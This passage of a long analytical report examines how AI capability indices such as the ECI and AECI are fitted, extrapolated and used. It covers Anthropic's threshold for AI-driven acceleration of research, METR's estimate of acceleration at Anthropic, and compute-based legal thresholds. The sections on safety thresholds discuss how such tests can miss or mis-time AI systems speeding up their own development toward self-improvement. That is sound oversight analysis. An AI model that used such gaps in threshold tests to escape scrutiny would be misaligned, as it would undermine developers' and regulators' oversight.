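Suppose three projects cost $200, $600 and $3,000 when people do them. An AI completes the first for $50 and the second for $150 but fails the third. For this same performance, the automation rate is 67%, dollars earned is $800, and autoflation is 16%, because the total cost falls from $3,800 to $3,200. The money measures also depend heavily on a few expensive projects. At least one project in the RLI cost more than $10,000, about 7% of the set's value, so completing it would count as much as completing 50 median projects.

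Both measures use prices that people charged before AI could do the work. If AI lowers the market price of animated adverts, the RLI will still value them at the old price. Consumer price indices have the same problem when they use a fixed basket of goods, which goes out of date as people buy different things. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was already shifting, that clients were combining skills in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

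Revenue follows current prices, but it depends on demand as well as capability. If a company halves its price and customers use the model three times as much, revenue rises by 50% without any change in the model. If a new rival forces the same price cut and usage stays the same, revenue halves while customers get the same work for less. Companies also usually report sales for all their models together, so revenue is hard to match with one model's index score.

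Revenue lags capability as well. A firm may need a year to approve a model, connect it to its systems and retrain staff, and by then several better models may be on sale. This year's spending therefore reflects both last year's models and buyers' hopes for next year's. Testing old and new models on the same tasks, with the same budget and tools, avoids most of these delays. Such a test can show that a new model completes 28 more projects or saves 3.6 hours, but the result applies only to that kind of work.

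## Reading trends, accelerations and forecasts in index points

Claims about the speed of AI progress usually rest on an index, because revenue and finished work lag behind capability. Analysts choose the best models over time, fit a line to their scores, look for a break in the line to judge whether progress is steady or speeding up, and extend the line to forecast when scores will reach a given level. Each step requires stronger assumptions about the scale than the one before it.

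### Choosing the models

Most analysts keep only the models that set a record when they came out. Epoch AI kept 17 of 149 models this way in its study of acceleration. Picking out record holders uses only the order of the scores, so it works even on an ordinal scale.

Different scales have different record holders, though. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1. In Lee's breakdown of the ECI, Astra was 4 points above Sol and 2 above Fable 5.1. Astra is therefore a new point on the ECI trend, but a trend of record scores on the Intelligence Index would leave it out.

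Record scores also contain some luck. Suppose equally able models come out together, and each score has an independent error with a 90% interval 5 points wide. The higher of two scores will be about 0.9 points too high on average, and the highest of ten will be about 2.3 points too high. If companies release more models each year, the record rises a little faster even when nothing else changes.

Epoch AI checked for such problems in its April 2026 report on acceleration by repeating its analysis with record holders, the main numbered releases of three companies, the best score available on each day, and daily values interpolated between records. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

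### Fitting the line

A straight line on the ECI means that scores rise by the same number of points each year. It shows steady gains in ability only if the ECI is an interval scale. According to Epoch AI's FAQ, the slope has no meaning on its own because the unit is arbitrary. Only a relative change in slope shows faster or slower progress.

Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained 0.55 raw units a year from 2023 onwards (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year. They refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks, and the median trend was 0.54 raw units a year. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. The refits couldn't test whether all the benchmarks follow the same curve, because each one assumed that they do.

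The starting date matters more. Adding the sparse data from 2019 to 2022 lowered the slope to 0.42 units a year. Either progress was slower in those years or the early scores are wrong, and a single trend line can't distinguish the two.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether companies had inflated the trend by tuning models for well-known tests. They compared nine benchmarks that companies report in their own announcements with ten that they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, but random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences as large. Ho and colleagues equate 0.12 units with a sixth of a year of progress, though at 0.55 units a year it is more than a fifth.

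### Looking for a break

To test for acceleration, an analyst fits two lines that meet at a breakpoint and compares their slopes. Epoch AI fitted the two lines at each of 5,000 possible breakpoint dates and kept the date with the smallest errors. The claim that progress sped up is valid only if a point represents the same gain in capability across the whole scale, because it compares gains made by weak models with gains made by strong ones.

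| Analysis | Break | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 onwards | April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, with earlier data | mid-2024 | – | – | about 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, December 2021 to December 2025 | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 | 1.85 |

The agreement between the three rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. However, two lines fit the data better than one in about 90% of resampled datasets on one criterion and 80% on another.

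Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data. It usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. This false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data. The real data fell just short of their threshold for an acceleration, a ratio of at least 2.

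The probability that an alarm reflects a real acceleration depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. If the method catches 95% of real accelerations, an alarm raises the probability of one from 50% to 71%, or from 20% to only 38%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report fitted eight curves to the early part of the data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. A pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch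 AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate.

An update by Epoch AI with data from September 2026 gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, the two trend lines were already 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace. A single trend line with a bend in it can't show such a jump, so some of the steeper slope after the bend may come from the jump rather than from faster progress.

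### Making an acceleration appear and disappear

Here are five imaginary record holders, one a year, on three scales that rank them identically:

| Year | Scale A | Scale B: points above 120 count double | Scale C: points above 120 count half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 130 | 140 | 125 |
| 5 | 140 | 160 | 130 |
| Yearly gain before and after year 3 | 10, then 10 | 10, then 20 | 10, then 5 |

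The pace of progress is constant on scale A, doubles on scale B and halves on scale C. Counting each point above 120 on scale B as half a point converts scale B back to scale A, and the acceleration disappears. If each benchmark can have its own curve relating scale values to scores, the three scales predict the same scores, so benchmark data cannot distinguish between them.

The best models had ECI scores of about 128 in April 2024. If each point above 128 represented 0.54 times as much ability as a point below it, the real break would disappear in the same way, and Epoch AI's two lines would become one straight line. This would require the scale to be distorted by that much, and at just that level.

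### The dispute over the 2024 acceleration

We can suspect a distortion partly because benchmarks changed at about the same time as the models. The 1.5-fold difference in slope between newer and older benchmarks grows to about 2-fold without the penalty that pulls estimated slopes towards each other. Many of the new tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding them may have shifted the meaning of "general capability" towards what the new models do best.

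The ECI formula corrects for steeper slopes if all benchmarks share one curve. If the correction failed completely, a slope 1.5 times as steep would stretch the scale by a factor of 1.5, and the ratio of 1.85 would shrink to about 1.2. A slope twice as steep would bring the ratio below 1, leaving no acceleration. Nobody has shown that the correction fails to that extent.

METR's older task set may have a similar seam, where 66 software actions that take under a minute meet a set of much longer tasks. Models' progress on the set sped up when they had solved about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly where the short actions run out. Scores can climb faster on long tasks because a long task resembles a chain of short ones that must all succeed. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its log-odds of success rise by 0.75 on a single step. On a ten-step task, its success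 rate goes from 35% to 60%, a log-odds rise of 1.02. The same improvement therefore looks 37% larger on the long task.

Some evidence suggests that the shorter and longer tasks in METR's set behave differently. Fitting the curve only to the longer tasks gave a steeper trend. Changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 solves every short task it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. More successes can lower the horizon only because a single curve is fitted to two kinds of task. If the ECI and the horizon both combine parts that behave differently, their agreement about 2024 adds less evidence than it seems to.

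WeirdML can't settle the dispute, because both sides can explain its results. It is one benchmark with a shallow slope, so its scores don't depend on how old and new tests are joined, and a single straight line fitted them best, as the distortion theory predicts. But Epoch AI suggests that models may not have sped up on WeirdML because it gives them only five attempts and no tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

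The evidence for a real change is strongest for the initial jump. Reasoning training sharply raised scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark already in use, so a switch between tests can't explain the jump. The evidence that models have also kept improving twice as fast is weaker. On METR's newest, harder tasks, time horizons have doubled about every 3.6 months, compared with about 7 months before 2024, but the trend could look steeper on longer tasks for the reason given above.

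Even a real acceleration may be limited to certain kinds of task. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore reward models automatically. Epoch AI warns that tasks without such checks may not have seen the same speedup.

### Extending the line

Extrapolating a trend requires assuming that points beyond today's best model will mean the same as points below it, and that whatever drove the trend will continue. The slower growth in computing power that Ho and colleagues mention could flatten the line, and AI systems that help with AI research could steepen it. Reinforcement learning also started from a very small share of training compute, so the gains from scaling it up may have taken unusually little compute.

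Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 on 9 November 2026 gives three extrapolations something to be checked against:

| Trend | Score implied for 9 November 2026 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, which ends in February 2025 | 146 | 28 points |
| Ho and colleagues' forecast from late 2025 | about 166 | 8 points |
| Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, September 2026 | 168 (90% interval 164 to 174) | 6 points |

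The first row shows what a person who ignored reasoning models would have expected, though nobody published it as a forecast. The second row converts Ho and colleagues' figure of 4.4 raw units for October 2028 into 192 ECI points and follows their line back to November 2026. Fable 5.2 reached 174 about seven months earlier than that line does.

The third forecast was for only two months ahead, and the outcome was at the edge of its interval. Part of the error arose because Epoch AI switched to its Bayesian method between the forecast and the outcome, and the switch raised stronger models' scores by about a point.

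A score 6 points above the line doesn't establish a second acceleration. Todd made a similar point in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* about an earlier result on agentic tasks, which was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, based partly on a trend in Anthropic's version of the index.

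Forecasts that convert the index into another unit add conversion error. In December 2025 Epoch AI used ECI scores to predict time horizons. Aigazine lists the prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 as 2.6 hours, while METR measured 4.9 hours. The miss equals about 4 ECI points, even though the formula had an R² of 0.92 on earlier models.

Even an accurate forecast of the ECI score would not show what the models can do. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. No known ECI score corresponds to that standard, so we can't predict when models will meet it by extending the trend line.

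### Asking forecasters for a future score

The answer to a survey question such as "What will the highest ECI score be at the end of next year?" depends on the edition of the index. For a question about whether any model would reach 168 by October 2026, the revision of GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 to 169 could have changed the answer from no to yes. It is better to name the edition, or to ask for the gap between the best model and GPT-5 as a multiple of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, though refits can still change it.

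Two forecasters who both answer "190" may also expect quite different things. By the formulas in earlier sections, a model at 190 would score about 97% on WeirdML, compared with 91% for a model at 174, and its time horizon would be about 12 times as long. Someone who follows benchmarks may picture a small improvement, and someone who follows time horizons a huge one. Asking forecasters to also predict a time horizon or a score on a named test would reveal the disagreement.

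### Measuring AI in human ranges

Some scenario models measure AI capability in units based on differences in ability between people. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI passing through levels such as superhuman coder, superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. In the project's later forecasting model, a superintelligence is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by about twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

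This unit has two advantages over a raw score. Readers already know that the best surgeon or programmer is better than a typical one, and the ratio of two gaps doesn't depend on an interval scale's zero or unit. However, the definition compares the sizes of gaps, so it needs a scale whose intervals stay equal well above the best human, where there are no people to calibrate it.

On Codeforces, for example, the median competitor has a rating of about 1150, judging by percentiles that OpenAI published, and the highest-rated person on the leaderboard used earlier had 3792. The gap is about 2,640 points. To lead the best human by twice that gap, a system would need a rating of about 9,100.

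The same ratings can be written as strengths, where a player with twice the strength has twice the odds of winning. Both scales give the same predictions for contest results. The best human is about four million times as strong as the median, so the gap between them practically equals the best human's strength. A lead of twice that gap means three times the best human's strength, which is a rating of only about 3,980. One version of Google Research's system has already been rated at 4,263 on past problems. It is therefore a superintelligence at competitive programming on the strength scale, but on the rating scale it has less than a tenth of the required lead.

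Forecast dates also depend on whether ability is treated as linear or exponential in index units. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed Domain Experts at 2.54 on its one-axis index and Top Performers at 4.53, with models gaining about 0.8 units a year. If these groups stand in for the median professional and the best human, a model that matches the best human needs about 4 more units, or five years, to exceed that level by twice the gap between the two groups. If ability is the exponential of those units, the same step takes about 1 unit, or 15 months. The lab's human positions are very uncertain, but better data on people wouldn't remove this difference.

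"The best human" also needs a definition. If ability follows a bell curve, the best person in a million is about 1.5 times as far above the median as the best in a thousand, so a profession with more members would have a longer unit. A scenario model can avoid most of these problems by defining its levels by observable results, such as doing every task of a company's best engineer at a stated cost and speed.

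### "30% smarter" and "ten times more capable"

In Epoch AI's September data, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 30% higher. It would be equally valid for the ECI to set the June 2024 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 1. The two scores would then be 0.21 and 2.2, and Fable 5.2's would be ten times higher than the October Sonnet's. Neither ratio measures how much more capable Fable 5.2 is, because both depend on the choice of anchor values.

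Company announcements contain real examples. When Elon Musk presented Grok 3 in February 2025, he called it an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2. On the ECI, Grok 3 scored 139.1 and the December 2024 version of Grok 2 scored 130.8. The 8.3-point gain can be expressed in several ways:

| What the multiple refers to | Grok 3 compared with Grok 2 |
|---|---|
| Odds of success on WeirdML | 1.9 times |
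| Expected time horizon | 3.6 times |
| Odds of success on ARC-AGI | 5.7 times |
| Training compute needed for the gain with methods unchanged, at the average Llama slope | 8 times |

These are all calculated from the fitted formulas, not measured on the two models. Musk's figure is close to the compute equivalent, so "a gain worth roughly ten times the training compute" would have been a defensible claim.

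Research papers can also mislead with multiples, even when the scale allows them. For example, Ho and colleagues claim, as mentioned earlier, that the step up to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step up to GPT-4. Their own ability estimates are 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5, so the later jump was 1.6 times as large. Converting these estimates into minutes with their time-horizon formula makes the later jump about 40 times as large. A writer who reports either figure should say whether it comes from the ability estimates or the time horizons.

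Percentages for acceleration need the same care. Epoch AI headlined a "90% acceleration" on the ECI, but its fitted slopes give 85% and its interval runs from 30% to 210%. For METR's time horizon, Epoch AI reported a 40% acceleration in October 2024, while Ho and colleagues cite a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 4, a 75% acceleration. Both figures compare growth rates of the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in hours, the horizon accelerates even when its doubling time is constant, and at these doubling times the yearly gain grows by hundreds of percent every year.

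## Setting safety thresholds and public policy by index scores

A safety threshold obliges a company or government to act when a model crosses it, whereas a forecaster can revise a wrong date. This section focuses mostly on Anthropic because it has published the most detail about using an index to set thresholds. Other official thresholds use human job levels, training compute or months of lag.

### A doubling of the pace of AI progress

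Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by compressing roughly two years of progress into one. Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in that loop.

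Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying computers. Anthropic therefore uses the overall pace of its models' progress to rule out AI-driven acceleration, reasoning that AI can't be accelerating capabilities that aren't accelerating. If they are accelerating, Anthropic still has to determine whether AI is the cause.

Even a perfectly straight trend line doesn't rule out that AI is speeding up progress. Suppose the easy ideas run out and progress led by people falls to half its old pace, but AI doubles that slower pace. The line stays straight, even though progress would be half as fast without AI. This is plausible, because Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its staff's use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress.

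### How Anthropic calculates the trend slope ratio

Anthropic introduced its test in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company fits the AECI to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, then keeps only the Anthropic models that set a record. Like Epoch AI, it fits two lines to the scores, but it chooses the breakpoint itself instead of searching for it. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

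Anthropic did this three times, with breakpoints at the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. These are the lowest and highest:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The same scores can therefore fall just short of a doubling or far exceed it. A later breakpoint leaves fewer models to determine the slope after it, and with a breakpoint at Opus 4.6, that slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

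A rough calculation shows how fragile this is. On Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview is about 8 points above Opus 4.6, and Anthropic announced it 61 days later. A line joining the two rises by 48 points a year. (Anthropic's fitted slope is steeper, since a fitted line doesn't have to pass through either model.) Small changes in the score or the date move the ratio across the threshold:

| Assumption | Slope | Ratio to the earlier 15.7 |
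|---|---|---|
| 8 points in 61 days | 48 points a year | 3.0 |
| Announcement one month later | 32 | 2.0 |
| Announcement two months later | 24 | 1.5 |
| Mythos Preview 3 points lower | 30 | 1.9 |
| Mythos Preview 3 points higher | 66 | 4.2 |

The announcement date is a business decision. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

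Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, to get error bars. It also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. Finally, it refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every model looks like a break in the trend when it is first released. This last check sensibly guards against false alarms, which were common in Ho and colleagues' simulations. Anthropic concluded that there was an upward bend but that its size varied significantly with the data and method. Its main concern was the choice of benchmarks, few of which were hard enough to pin down Mythos Preview's score. Neither these checks nor Ho and colleagues' refits could test the spacing of the scale.

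### Eight months of progress in two

Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6. One outside analyst multiplied those two months by the ratio of 4.3 to get about 8.6 months of progress. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the analyst converted that gain into a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. If the horizon kept doubling every month, AI could do tasks more than five working years long by the end of 2026.

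The analyst didn't think that last step was likely, and it didn't happen. METR's November estimate for the best public models was at most 27 hours, so the conversion probably gave too high a figure even before the extrapolation.

The 8.6-month figure also depends on the method. At the old pace of 15.7 points a year, a gain of 8 points is about six months of progress. By the next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had corrected the mistake in its anchor model, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend line rising by 13.6 points a year. That put it five months ahead of the line, or about seven months of progress in two months.

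Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old trend, but it came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, so the new model had little time to help. Its score is therefore weak evidence for the view, held by some readers, that Mythos Preview hadn't sped up Anthropic's research. A better argument against a speedup is that Mythos Preview probably belongs to a new, larger size of model. A company that moves up a size gets a one-time gain, and its next models improve at the old pace from a higher starting point. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks than to public ones, which would make the jump look larger on the AECI than on the ECI.

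### Why Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that the bend didn't reflect a doubling caused by AI.

Anthropic attributed the gains to human research. The people involved said in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the advances are secret. It gave external reviewers more detail.

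It also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend in the slope couldn't show what Mythos Preview would do for its successors. This is correct, but it also means the test can't warn about a new model before release. It can only show, one generation late, that an earlier model may have crossed the threshold.

The third reason concerns a survey in which technical staff estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than no AI at all. The geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic argued that this doesn't make progress four times as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. By its estimate, overall progress rose less than twofold, and doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. The argument is easier to follow as a formula:

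progress multiplier = ( productivity multiplier )^e

Here e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly progress responds to more research labour when compute stays fixed. If doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, e is 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. That implies an e of 0.40, in which case a 5.6-fold gain would double the pace. The same survey result is therefore either very far from the threshold or quite close to it, depending on the value of e, which nobody has measured well.

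The fourfold figure is doubtful. It came from an informal opt-in poll with 130 responses, fixed answer options and an example of 1.25-fold that may have influenced people. According to Anthropic, METR suspected that the answers were too high. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Another reason for caution is METR's own trial, in which developers who were slower with AI believed they were faster.

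Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions and found the contributions were smaller than first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic admits it looked mainly into positive claims, so it may have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

Anthropic instead gave most weight to its experience of using Mythos Preview every day. It judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

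### Later Claude models

Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, "on the expected trendline of improvement". In September it scored three recent models with one edition of the AECI, according to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1:

| Model | Released | AECI | 95% interval | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
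| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |

All three were above the old trend line by about the same margin. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was a "one-time event" that raised the trend line without making it steeper.

Three models in about three months can't establish this. At the old pace, scores rise 3.4 points in three months, and at twice that pace they rise 6.8. This 3.4-point difference is about a third of the width of each interval, though some of the error affects all three models equally and cancels out. The intervals also extend further up than down. For Mythos 5.1, the interval runs from 3.8 points below the score to 7.0 above it, so the data rule out a much weaker model more firmly than a much stronger one.

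Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.2 scored about 8 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the public ECI. The public ECI is a different index from the AECI, but a second jump of that size makes it hard to see the first as a one-time event.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was accelerating its research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

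| Version of the calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The April jump alone can't account for the ratio of 1.9. If the pace had stayed at 13.6 points a year, with one extra jump of 5.8 points, the year's gain would be 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old pace. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's data also covered models Anthropic hadn't released. The AECI trend in the system cards uses released models, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discusses two models that the company doesn't plan to release. Anyone outside the company who recalculates the ratio from public scores may therefore get a different answer.

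METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The difference matters for the policy too, because "the pace of AI progress" could mean one company's pace or the whole industry's.

The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, which METR guesses is about 80% of the current acceleration. The current pace is 1.9 times the old one, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI on its own would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Applying the same 80% to METR's wider range for overall acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, gives 1.2 to 2.6 times, and a doubling is well inside that range. METR says faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but factors other than AI probably played a larger part in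 late 2025.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's February risk report was also hard to check because, according to METR, it relied substantially on non-public evaluations, monitoring and a staff survey.

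In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later and again didn't declare the threshold crossed. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate. In an earlier post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) had written that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. The objection to Anthropic is much better supported than the extrapolation. If the index is a rule-out test, an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 means that the test hasn't ruled out a doubling. But a ratio of two past slopes doesn't show whether the later slope will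 continue, let alone increase.

### What a ratio of 1.9 means when the spacing is assumed

Like the 2024 break on the ECI, METR's 1.9 ratio would disappear if points above the break represented about half as much ability as points below it. But the ratio would reach the threshold of 2.0 if each point above the October 2025 level represented just 1.05 times as much ability as a point below it. Nobody can determine the spacing to within 5%, so the data can't show whether Anthropic has reached a doubling.

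Time horizons provide a partial check in a second unit. If the pace of progress doubles, their doubling time should halve. It has fallen from 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025 to about 110 now, so the pace in this unit has risen by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, close to METR's 1.4 for all developers. Progress is faster in both units, but it has not clearly doubled across the industry in either.

The index may also measure the wrong abilities for setting a safety threshold. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR tested it on a contest to train a small language model quickly, and it did markedly better than earlier Claude models. It was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR thinks AI research depends heavily on that kind of judgement. Most benchmarks in an index have clear answers, so a model could gain many points without becoming much better at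 choosing which experiments to run.

The ratio is still worth calculating as a reason to investigate. Anthropic could make it harder to dispute by fixing the breakpoint, benchmarks and list of eligible models before it trains the next model, and by stating in advance what it will do if the interval includes 2.

### Thresholds stated as human jobs

The other half of Anthropic's threshold doesn't use the index. A model crosses it by being able to replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. This only requires ranking the model at or above the staff, so uneven spacing between index points doesn't matter. However, it is difficult to decide when a model has reached that level.

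Anthropic used to rely on research tasks whose scores it had matched to hours of skilled human work. In one, a model speeds up a piece of code, and Anthropic equated a 4-fold speedup with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard software around it, just below the 8-hour mark, and 427-fold with experimental software, well above the 40-hour mark. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold with the standard software. By then recent models had passed the human marks on nearly all these tasks, and Anthropic stopped using the tasks as evidence. A model that fails such a task probably can't do the job, but passing doesn't show that it can.

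Its replacement, CoBench, uses real problems that Anthropic's engineers have solved. The model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they were at the time and has to find the cause of the problem. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and no model has scored that high. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1 on CoBench but slightly lower on the AECI. Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful, so CoBench may have ranked these two models wrongly.

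OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also defines a threshold by comparison to a job. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One route to the "Critical" level is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), and to keep doing so for several months. The step from o1 to o3 was 3.5 to 4.4 ECI points, depending on the edition, so repeating it every four weeks would add 46 to 57 points a year. Anthropic's move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was about that fast on its own index, but only for two months. Requiring the pace to last protects against mistaking one jump for a trend.

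Thresholds for biological weapons have a similar form. Anthropic asks whether a model gives people with basic technical training significant help in making known weapons and, at a higher level, whether it can substitute for scarce experts in developing new ones. Time saved is a poor guide to the higher level, which depends on expert judgement. In tests of Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz quotes from its system card, graders estimated that the participants' reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 with Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

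### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers mostly base thresholds on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and includes the compute for later fine-tuning. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, and compute has a true zero, so nobody needs to argue about which benchmarks to include or whether the units are evenly spaced.

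The capability achievable with a given amount of compute rises over time, though. The tenfold difference between the two laws' thresholds corresponds to about 9 ECI points at the average Llama slope. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 7 points a year, so a model just under either threshold in 2026 should score about 14 points higher than one just under it in 2024. If the thresholds are meant to mark a fixed level of danger, they become more lenient every year.

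Compute also doesn't capture gains from distillation and longer reasoning, so a distilled model can fall below a threshold that its teacher exceeds. Under the EU law, the European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses none.

A legal threshold on an index score could cover different models after the index changes its tests. Suppose a law had applied to every model above 70 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. It would have covered Claude Fable 5, which scored 81 in June 2026, but exempted the stronger Fable 5.2, which scored 65 in November, because Artificial Analysis had replaced the tests in between. A law could instead name a reference model and a fixed set of tests, and apply to any model that does better than the reference on most of them. That rule depends only on which model does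 better on each test, so changing the scale would not affect it. But models would eventually reach the top of the tests' range, and lawmakers would have to replace them.

### Official gaps between countries

Governments also describe capability gaps in months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, has described Chinese models as some months behind the leading American ones. Such figures matter in debates about chip export controls. Like any lag in months, they depend on the evaluator's trend line.

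Evaluators usually compare countries by their best models, which favours the country that releases more models. If one country has ten models and another has two, all equally able, and each score's 90% interval is 5 points wide, luck alone puts the first country about 1.4 points ahead, or roughly one month of progress.

The comparison also depends on which models are included. For months Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so a comparison of publicly available models would have understated what American companies could build. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Leaving such models out is right for judging what an ordinary user or attacker can get, but not for judging which country's laboratories are ahead.

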